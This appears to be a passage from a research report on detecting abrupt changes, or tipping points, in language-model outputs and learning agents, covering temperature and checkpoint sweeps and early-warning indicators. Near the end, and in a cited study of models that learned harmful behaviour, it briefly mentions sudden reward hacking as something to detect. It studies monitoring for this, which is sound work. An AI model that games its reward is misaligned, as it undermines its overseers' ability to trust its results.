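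The location of the peak also depends on the scale of the sweep. *Learning by Confusion Locates a Parametrization-Dependent Fisher Information Maximum* (Issa and Scalettar, 2026) analyzes a closely related method on physicists' models of magnets and finds that the same data give different boundaries on grids spaced evenly in T, log T or 1/T. In the example above with T₀ = 0.5, the peak would be at 0.50 on the T grid, 0.57 on the log T grid and about 0.65 on the 1/T grid. The scale hardly matters when the change is steep; with w = 0.01, the three locations differ by less than 0.002.

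### Prompts and training checkpoints

Arnold and colleagues first tried a case with a known answer. They gave models the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?" with different whole numbers for T. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the distance peaked at 42 and was nearly flat elsewhere. A chat-tuned Llama 3 also changed its answers at 42, but the models without chat tuning did not.

When the prompt was the number alone, all the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021. The likely cause is that their tokenizers encode numbers in a range below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 upward as two. A test of the models' accuracy would probably have missed this, because a bare number has no correct continuation.

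The training experiment compared checkpoints of a Pythia model saved every 1,000 steps. With L = 6, the outputs changed most at the start of training and again near step 80,000, around when the weights in one layer also shifted. With L = 1 and very short prompts, sharp peaks appeared near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000, but these were outliers in which a single checkpoint behaved differently and the next had largely returned to the old behavior. Comparing the checkpoints on either side of a suspicious one reveals such cases, and a larger L averages them out.

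Other researchers compare each checkpoint with a fixed reference, much as Pan and colleagues compared agents with a trusted policy. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), the distance between medical language models and their starting models grew mostly within the first 2 billion tokens of further training, then leveled off. The steepest part of such a curve, rather than its highest point, shows where the model changed fastest.

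The same idea can reveal whether a company has changed the model behind its service. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proves that at very low temperature, a small change to the weights is nearly impossible to detect if one next token is clearly the most likely, but very easy to detect if two are tied for most likely. Its test therefore uses prompts that produce ties. With such prompts, even a small change in the model can produce a large distance between outputs.

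### Temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its next token. The model gives every token a score, and the sampling program divides the scores by the temperature, T, before turning them into probabilities. At T = 1 the model uses the probabilities it learned. Near zero it nearly always picks the most likely token, and at very high temperatures it picks almost at random.

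For the smallest Pythia model and one prompt, Arnold and colleagues found peaks at about 0.02 and 0.5. They describe the output as frozen below the first peak, sensible between the two and random above the second. But they also found a peak like the second one in a basic model that picks each word according to its overall frequency, regardless of the other words. They therefore think "crossover" is probably a better description than "phase transition".

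Other studies put the boundary elsewhere. *Critical Phase Transition in Large Language Models* (Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima, 2024) places it near 1 for GPT-2, and *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2025) places it near 0.8 for two newer models.

| Study | Model | What was measured | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million parameters | Distance between ten-token outputs | 0.02 and 0.5 |
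| Nakaishi and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Correlations between word classes, up to 512 words apart | About 1 |
| Mikhaylovskiy | Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini | Repetition in long texts | About 0.8 |

These results do not necessarily conflict, because a text can become repetitive at one temperature and start to lose its meaning at another. But the value of 0.8 is approximate, because Mikhaylovskiy sampled ten texts at each temperature and used steps of 0.3, so the nearest tested values were 0.7 and 1.0. The change between them may be steep, but the steps are too large to show whether it is a jump.

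### Why a peak does not prove a phase transition

The probability curve with w = 0.1 is smooth, yet its Fisher information has a clear peak. In physics, a phase transition is a singularity that exists only in an infinitely large system. Finite systems show a rounded version that sharpens as the system grows, so researchers have to repeat the measurement at several sizes to identify a phase transition. Du, Liardi and colleagues (2026) did this for a simulated network of spiking neurons in *Fisher Information Metric as a model-free measure of proximity to criticality*. As they added neurons and lengthened the simulation, the peak grew taller and its location converged to the known critical point.

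For a language model's output, the natural measure of size is the length of the text. Longer texts contain more evidence, so the peak in total Fisher information can grow even without a phase transition. If each of N tokens independently follows the same smooth curve, the total is N times as large as for one token. A test should therefore use the Fisher information per token, whose peak grows and narrows with length at many phase transitions but keeps the same height and width at a smooth crossover with independent tokens. The growth can be slow. In the two-dimensional Ising model it is only logarithmic, so a test would have to cover a wide range of sizes. Longer texts also need a finer grid of temperatures, because D approaches 1 everywhere once a single text is enough to tell neighboring temperatures apart.

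Tests with Fisher information can put a transition in the wrong place or miss it, even when repeated. Arnold, Lörch and colleagues (2023) explain in *Machine learning phase transitions* why classifiers trained on certain magnetic systems give a peak away from the true critical point. Fisher information depends on the second derivative of the free energy, and the singularity in these systems is too weak to appear in that derivative.

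A sudden change may also come from the last step of producing the output. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) trained models to prefer a word over a near-synonym, such as "shame" over "guilt". A measure that combined the output probabilities with the similarity between words' internal vectors sometimes jumped within a single training step. The jumps persisted when the word vectors were kept fixed, so changes in the vectors could not have caused them. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni trace the jumps to softmax, the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities.

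Differences in length can mislead too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models that had learned harmful behavior seemed to recover after very few good examples, but differences in response length largely explained the apparent recovery. Anyone who finds a peak should check whether it remains when the compared texts have the same length.

### Slow convergence in GPT-2

Nakaishi and colleagues did vary the size. They replaced each word that GPT-2 wrote with its word class, such as noun or verb, and calculated the correlations between classes at different positions, using 160,000 texts per temperature. At T = 0.3, the correlation between proper nouns leveled off above zero as the distance between them grew, as expected from repetitive text. At T = 1, it fell as a power of the distance.

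They then added up the correlations over texts of different lengths. The total kept growing with length below about T = 1 and leveled off above it. This is better evidence of a phase transition than a single peak. They found similar transitions in a Japanese GPT-2 and a small Pythia model. But the texts had at most 512 words and the models at most 361 million parameters, while a true singularity would require unlimited context and an infinitely large model.

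Nakaishi and colleagues give one of the few reports of slowing in a language model's output. They measured the share of proper nouns at each position, averaged over many texts. At temperatures of 0.5 and below or 1.5 and above, this share settled within about 100 words of the start. Between 0.9 and 1.2, it took much longer, which they call critical slowing down. They did not disturb the model partway through a text, so the result describes how texts move away from a common starting point.

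In practice, slowing convergence would be a poor warning of the boundary, because slow convergence is normal for readable text. In a collection of ordinary web text, the share of proper nouns followed almost the same course as in GPT-2's output at a temperature of 0.9. Moving the temperature from its default of 1 far enough in either direction to spoil the output makes convergence faster. In principle, someone who lowered the temperature from 2 could see the slowing at 1.2, before reaching the boundary.

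Power-law correlations are not reliable evidence of a critical temperature either. In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) built an artificial language in which every text branches from a single root, like a family tree. They could calculate each next-word probability exactly, so training errors could not affect the result. The correlations followed a power law at every temperature they tested, and the exponent changed smoothly with temperature.

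This happens because correlations shrink by a constant factor with each step along the tree's branches, but the number of steps between two words grows only with the logarithm of their distance in the text. An exponential decay along the tree therefore becomes a power law in the text. Kühn and Rosenow do not rule out a transition in real language models, which have a richer structure and which Nakaishi and colleagues measured differently. But their result makes the dependence on text length the more important part of the evidence for a transition in GPT-2.

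### Designing a sweep

A sweep should start with a coarse grid to find the region worth examining. In *On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation* (2026), translations by a Llama 2 model averaged 1.2 times the length of the source at T = 1.0 and 46 times at T = 1.5. The next step would be to test temperatures between these two, perhaps 0.05 apart. This test should use new samples, because the highest of many noisy peaks is likely to be partly due to chance. If the estimated width w stops shrinking as the grid gets finer, the change has a measurable width. If w keeps shrinking with the spacing, the change is too steep for the grid to measure.

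Repeating the sampling with different random seeds shows how much a peak varies by chance. For a sweep over checkpoints, the experimenter also needs several training runs, since one run cannot show whether a change near step 80,000 is typical. Locating the boundary separately in each run works best, because averaging across runs can hide jumps.

When the aim is only to locate a boundary, every sample should start with a fresh context. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that once a behavior appears in a conversation, it tends to persist in later turns, most strongly for refusals. Reusing a conversation would therefore mix the effect of the current setting with that of earlier ones.

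A test for hysteresis, by contrast, needs a single continuing context. For temperature, the experimenter changes T while the model continues the same text, and checks whether repetition that began at T = 0.3 persists after T returns to 1. One measure of hysteresis is the area between the outward and return paths. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) calculates this area for an agent's simulated mood. The area was zero for an agent without memory of its mood, and rose from 6.85 to 21.19 as the experimenters gave the mood more inertia. Since inertia alone can separate the two paths, the experimenter should check whether the gap between them closes in a slower sweep.

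Experiments also need to control for conversation length. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested whether models recover after a user has repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. After a reset, the study's measure of hysteresis was 0.303, compared with −0.007 after a neutral conversation with the same number of turns. The lasting effect therefore came from the user's arguments for the wrong answer, not from the number of turns.

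## When the warning signs fail

Rising variance and autocorrelation reliably signal an approaching tipping point only under certain conditions, which agents can easily violate. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026), a review of climate warnings, lists the usual conditions. A stable state must slowly approach a bifurcation at which it loses stability. The noise must be weak and simple. The data must be good enough to show how fast the system recovers, and whatever drives the change must move slowly in a consistent direction. The measured quantity must also respond to the slowing recovery, which is a particular problem with agents. Du Plessis and colleagues note that it is often unclear how to check whether a system meets such conditions.

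### Drift that is too fast

If conditions change too quickly, a system can lose track of its own stable state and tip, even though that state would be stable if the change stopped at any point. This is rate-induced tipping. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, compare it to a ball in a valley that slides sideways without changing shape. The faster the valley moves, the higher the ball rides up its side. Their model is

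dx/dt = (x + λ)² − 1

For any fixed λ, the system recovers from small disturbances at rate 2. If λ rises at a steady speed v, substituting y = −(x + λ) gives dy/dt = (1 − v) − y², which is the fold equation from the start of the report with m = 1 − v. The system therefore tips if v stays above 1, but a short burst of faster drift need not tip it. In Ritchie and Sieber's simulations, λ rises by 3 in total, and without noise the system tips only if the peak speed exceeds 3.

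Variance and autocorrelation rose late in these simulations. When the drift was fastest, the autocorrelation had only just begun to rise and the variance had hardly changed. The system was most likely to tip about 1.5 time units later, so the indicators still gave a short warning.

In an agent, this warning can disappear. If the earlier controller (u = −0.5x, action limit 1, a = 1.2) has a target that moves a distance d at every step, the agent trails the target by d/0.3 on average.

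| Target speed d | Average lag | Border of recovery | Share of maximum action in use | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0% | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 83% | 0.70 |

At d = 0.6, the lag reaches the border and the agent permanently loses its target. With weak noise, the autocorrelation stays at 0.70 until then, because the agent's response is linear up to its limit. The lag and the share of the action in use are much better warnings. Something similar could happen during training if a reward weight changes faster than the agent can adapt.

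### Strong or persistent noise

The risk of noise-induced tipping rises steeply with the size of the noise. In the fold equation at m = 0.25, Kramers' formula, a standard approximation, gives an average wait before a jump of about 26,000 time units when the noise has size s = 0.2, but only about 260 when s = 0.3. The recovery rate is 1 in both cases, so a small increase in an agent's exploration or sampling temperature could turn a rare failure into a common one without slowing recovery. If the noise level also stays constant, nothing about the system changes before the jump.

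Even so, records of such jumps can seem to contain a warning. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) simulated a system with a single stable state, which cannot tip, and selected the runs with unusually large random excursions. Variance and autocorrelation still tended to rise before these excursions. A rare excursion usually happens fast, as a series of steps in the same direction, which raises both indicators.

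For failures caused by noise, it is more useful to measure how often they occur and how large a disturbance the agent can withstand. Brief visits to the bad state are also informative. In a system with two stable states, noise may move the system back and forth between them before it settles in the new one, which is called flickering. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo (2025), in *Deep Learning and Dynamical Systems Approaches to Critical Transitions*, trained a neural network to distinguish flickering from an increase in noise alone. On six simulated systems, variance did little better than guessing, while the network did much better. The network also detected flickering in some body-temperature records of hibernating dormice but missed it in two others. In a language agent, flickering might appear as short lapses into a bad behavior that end without intervention.

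Noise that persists from one step to the next can cause false alarms. Suppose half of any disturbance remains after one step. With independent noise, the system's autocorrelation is 0.5. If the noise also has an autocorrelation of 0.5, the system's rises to 0.8, although it recovers just as fast. This could happen to an agent that starts receiving similar tasks in blocks rather than in random order. The two-copy test avoids the problem because both copies receive the same noise.

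### Abrupt changes without slowing

Some abrupt changes, such as optimum switches, do not involve a loss of stability. *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* (2021) describes a related paradox in physics. Many sudden shifts resemble first-order phase transitions, such as freezing, but slowing down belongs to second-order ones, in which the old and new states merge continuously. The paper tries to resolve this using metastable states, which persist after a different state has become more favorable. A system can slow down before the shift if it stays in a metastable state until that state becomes unstable. If noise pushes the system out earlier, much of the slowing never appears.

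The indicators can even fall as the danger grows. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, consider a valley that narrows by a factor k but keeps its depth. The system then recovers k² times as fast, and its variance falls by a factor of k². The fluctuations shrink in proportion to the distance to the border, so each is as likely as before to cross it, but they come k² times as often. Titus and colleagues simulated 5,000 populations that were losing territory to a competitor. Variance and autocorrelation fell by more than half, yet every population had collapsed by time 871.

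Retraining could have this effect on an agent. Suppose the environment of the earlier controller becomes less stable, with a rising from 1.2 to 1.8, and retraining makes the agent correct more strongly, with u = −1.6x instead of −0.5x. The autocorrelation falls from 0.7 to 0.2 and the variance falls by nearly half, which looks like an improvement. But if the action limit is still 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the distance to the border shrinks from about 12 standard deviations of x to about 4. An alarm for falling indicators would not solve the problem, because they also fall when a system really becomes safer, but testing the system with large pushes would distinguish the two cases.

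### Measurements and sample size

As the coordination game showed, an average reward can hide slowing that is obvious in another variable. The direction of the noise also matters. *Early warning signals* (2013) describes research in which the direction of the noise, relative to the directions in which the system recovers, determined whether the indicators were detectable. If random events rarely disturb an agent in the direction that is losing stability, even a perfect recording of its state will show little warning. Experimenters can get around this by pushing the agent in several directions themselves.

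Short records are a more common problem. For n samples with autocorrelation r, the standard error of the estimated autocorrelation is approximately

√((1 − r²)/n)

With 50 samples and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.7, the standard error of the estimated autocorrelation is 0.10, so a rise to 0.8 is only as large as the typical error. Variance is no better, because the same slowing would raise it by 42 percent and its standard error is about 34 percent. At the 5 percent significance level, detecting a rise in autocorrelation from 0.7 to 0.8 in 80 percent of cases takes about 680 samples before the change and another 680 after it.

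Measuring more often over the same period helps little. In this example, even continuous measurement would reduce the standard error of the recovery rate only from about 0.14 to 0.12, because the number of independent disturbances depends mainly on the length of the record. A simulator can provide long records at each setting, or many short ones in parallel, but a single training run cannot, because the agent changes while the experimenter collects the data.

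### The record in other sciences

Slowing is measurable under good conditions. In their laser experiment, Marconi and colleagues knew where the threshold was and could disturb the right variable as often as they liked. Individual responses near the threshold still varied widely, so they averaged over 100 disturbances at each fixed pump power. The late peak described earlier appeared when they raised the pump power. When they lowered it, the response time grew steadily as the laser approached the threshold from the other side. An experimenter who finds no warning while raising a parameter that affects an agent's behavior should therefore also try lowering it.

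The brain is a much harder case. In *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) analyzed 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 28 people, covering 105 seizures. They calculated variance and autocorrelation in windows of about 20 seconds at 1,647 sites, and compared the four hours before each seizure with the rest of the recording. They repeated the comparison with 19 sets of randomized seizure times to see what differences chance alone could produce.

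Autocorrelation differed significantly before seizures at 235 sites, and variance did at 190. If the sites were independent, chance would produce about 82. But most of the significant sites pointed to faster recovery rather than slower. Only two or three people showed signs of slowing, at 1 to 2 percent of their sites. Both indicators also followed daily rhythms, including the sleep-wake cycle. An agent that serves people may have daily rhythms too, because its users and their requests change over the day.

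In the newest ecological test, critical slowing down occurs in theory but is of little practical use. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues monitored ten honeybee colonies in northern Italy for *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026). Five colonies had severe mite infestations and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing the two groups, where 0.5 is chance.

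| Indicator from hive temperature | Daily averages | Every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

With ten colonies, these values are very uncertain, but the simplest measure did best. In mathematical models, a colony does slow down before it collapses at a transcritical bifurcation. But when Proverbio and colleagues simulated one of these models for a year, they found no lasting significant signal, no matter how often they sampled. With longer records, a signal took about 1,600 days to appear. The real data had further problems, because hive temperature sometimes stayed steady while the colony shrank, and its fluctuations were strongly persistent.

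Larger collections of data show similar results. The review *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) reports that a meta-analysis of over 200 studies found mixed results, with many poor predictions in ecology. It also describes a large test by Burthe and colleagues. For variance, 9 percent of the results were true positives, 53 percent were false positives and 38 percent were false negatives, so about 15 percent of the alarms were correct. For autocorrelation, the figures were 13, 47 and 40 percent, so about 21 percent of the alarms were correct.

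Studying only systems that collapsed can make the indicators look better than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations under constant conditions, so no bifurcation was approaching. Of 1,000 simulated populations, 266 collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to trend upward before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole. A researcher who had only the 266 collapses could conclude that the indicators work. A prosecutor makes a similar error by treating a small chance that an innocent person would fit the evidence as a small chance that the accused is innocent.

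Boettiger and Hastings recommend replicated experiments, which avoid this bias by keeping every run. This is easy with agents, provided researchers also publish the runs in which nothing happened. Fitting an explicit model of an approaching fold also helped, since it gave no sign of a bifurcation in any of the 266 cases.

### False alarms when tipping points are rare

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if tipping points are rare. If 2 percent of sweeps contain one, and a detector catches 80 percent of these but also raises an alarm in 10 percent of the others, about 86 percent of its alarms will be false.

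| | Sweeps | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With a tipping point | 20 | 16 |
| Without a tipping point | 980 | 98 |
| Total | 1,000 | 114 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms (14 percent) are correct. When there is no alarm, the chance of a tipping point falls from 2 percent to about 0.5 percent. The AUROC does not reflect the high share of false alarms because it does not depend on how common tipping points are. Many studies test equal numbers of tipping and non-tipping runs, and in such a test 89 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

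Whether 14 percent is good enough depends on how the cost of responding to an alarm compares with the loss it could prevent. If the cost is always the same and responding to a correct alarm prevents the whole loss, responding is worthwhile when the loss is more than about seven times the cost. Pausing a sweep to run more tests could easily meet this standard, while abandoning an expensive training run might not. If a second test had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the first test's, applying it only after an alarm would raise the share of correct alarms to 57 percent but reduce the share of tipping points caught from 80 to 64 percent.

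Du Plessis and colleagues add that a prediction needs a time limit before anyone can measure its skill. A warning that an agent will change can be proved wrong only if it sets a limit, such as within the next 500 updates or before the task reaches size 20.

### Detectors trained on simulated tipping points

Some researchers have replaced fixed indicators with neural networks that learn to recognize approaching transitions. Real examples are scarce, so they train the networks on simulations. In *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems*, Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues (2022) trained networks only on phase transitions in the two-dimensional Ising model of a magnet. The best AUROC was 0.94 on a simulated vegetation collapse and 0.97 on a model of sea ice. On abrupt shifts in four large climate models, the best AUROC ranged from 0.90 to below 0.5. Dylewsky and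 colleagues chose these shifts for their abruptness, without knowing the mechanism, and suggest that many may have had no precursor to detect.

Babazadeh Maghsoodlo trained another network to distinguish fold, Hopf and transcritical bifurcations from runs without a bifurcation. Its accuracy held up in most of six test systems as the noise became more persistent, but fell in some systems with folds.

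The most flexible of these detectors is TipPFN, described in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026). It was trained on about 270,000 simulated systems, each containing a fold, Hopf or transcritical bifurcation that drives a random network of other variables. It estimates how far the control parameter still is from the bifurcation, as a share of its starting distance. Without retraining, it can also use up to three example runs from the same system with known distances.

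| Test | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples | Rising variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold in a harvested population | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Rate-induced tipping, moving fold | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Rate-induced tipping, ocean circulation | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Rate-induced tipping, carbon release from soil | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Human epileptic seizures | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Average over 12 datasets unlike the training data | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

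Without examples, TipPFN is only slightly better on average than the trend in variance, and in the ocean model it usually ranks the runs in the wrong order. Two examples make a large difference, but these can include runs that tipped, which give the detector data from beyond the threshold. In the simulated tests, some of the variables TipPFN observed also responded directly to the control parameter, and Sevinchan and colleagues acknowledge that this gave it part of its advantage. None of the methods did much better than chance on the seizures.

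*Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) presents a different method for rate-induced tipping. It fits a linear model to functions of the system's state, as Redman's analysis of trained agents does, and uses the model's prediction error as the warning signal. This error can grow when the system stops following its moving stable state. The model also takes as input the condition driving the change, such as the amount of fresh water entering the ocean.

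On simulated rate-induced tipping, this indicator separated tipping from non-tipping runs better than variance and autocorrelation did. But in two of the tests, conditions changed twice as fast in the tipping runs as in the others, and in the ocean model more than three times as fast. An indicator that takes these conditions as input might partly detect how fast they change rather than a loss of tracking. One of the tests uses Ritchie and Sieber's model slightly below the critical speed, so the system tips only with the help of noise.

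A harder test used ten runs of a NASA climate model under the same emissions scenario. The Atlantic circulation weakened greatly in two of them, and the indicator rose earlier and more strongly in those two. The test used the flow of sea ice through the Denmark Strait as the driving condition. An earlier study of the same runs had already linked that flow to the weakening, so the choice benefited from hindsight.

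Nathaniel and colleagues also show that this signal does not always appear. If the fitted model describes the system perfectly, its error can stay at zero while the system tips. A rise in the error is hard to interpret without similar runs that did not tip. Climate scientists have only one real ocean, but someone testing an agent can repeat a sweep at half the speed for comparison.

None of these tests involved a trained agent, and the simulated systems resemble some agents more than others. The closest match is a frozen controller with a continuous state, small random disturbances and a slowly changing environment. A training run is less similar, because the noise changes as the policy changes and the critical direction may be hard to find among millions of weights. A language agent that passes or fails a 40-step task is less similar still. TipPFN's training data also contains no switches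 from one optimum to another and no behaviors that spread because reward favors them, so there is little reason to trust its estimates for sudden reward hacking.

Researchers could fill this gap with simulated agents whose tipping points they can calculate, such as Q-learners in coordination games. They could train a detector on some games, then test it on other games and later on deep networks. These tests would include many runs that change abruptly without a bifurcation. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) follows a similar plan for ocean circulation, with a network trained on many simulated runs in which bifurcations, noise and fast drift all contribute to tipping. Agents suit this approach because a small simulator can produce new runs quickly, and the experimenter can choose how many of them tip.
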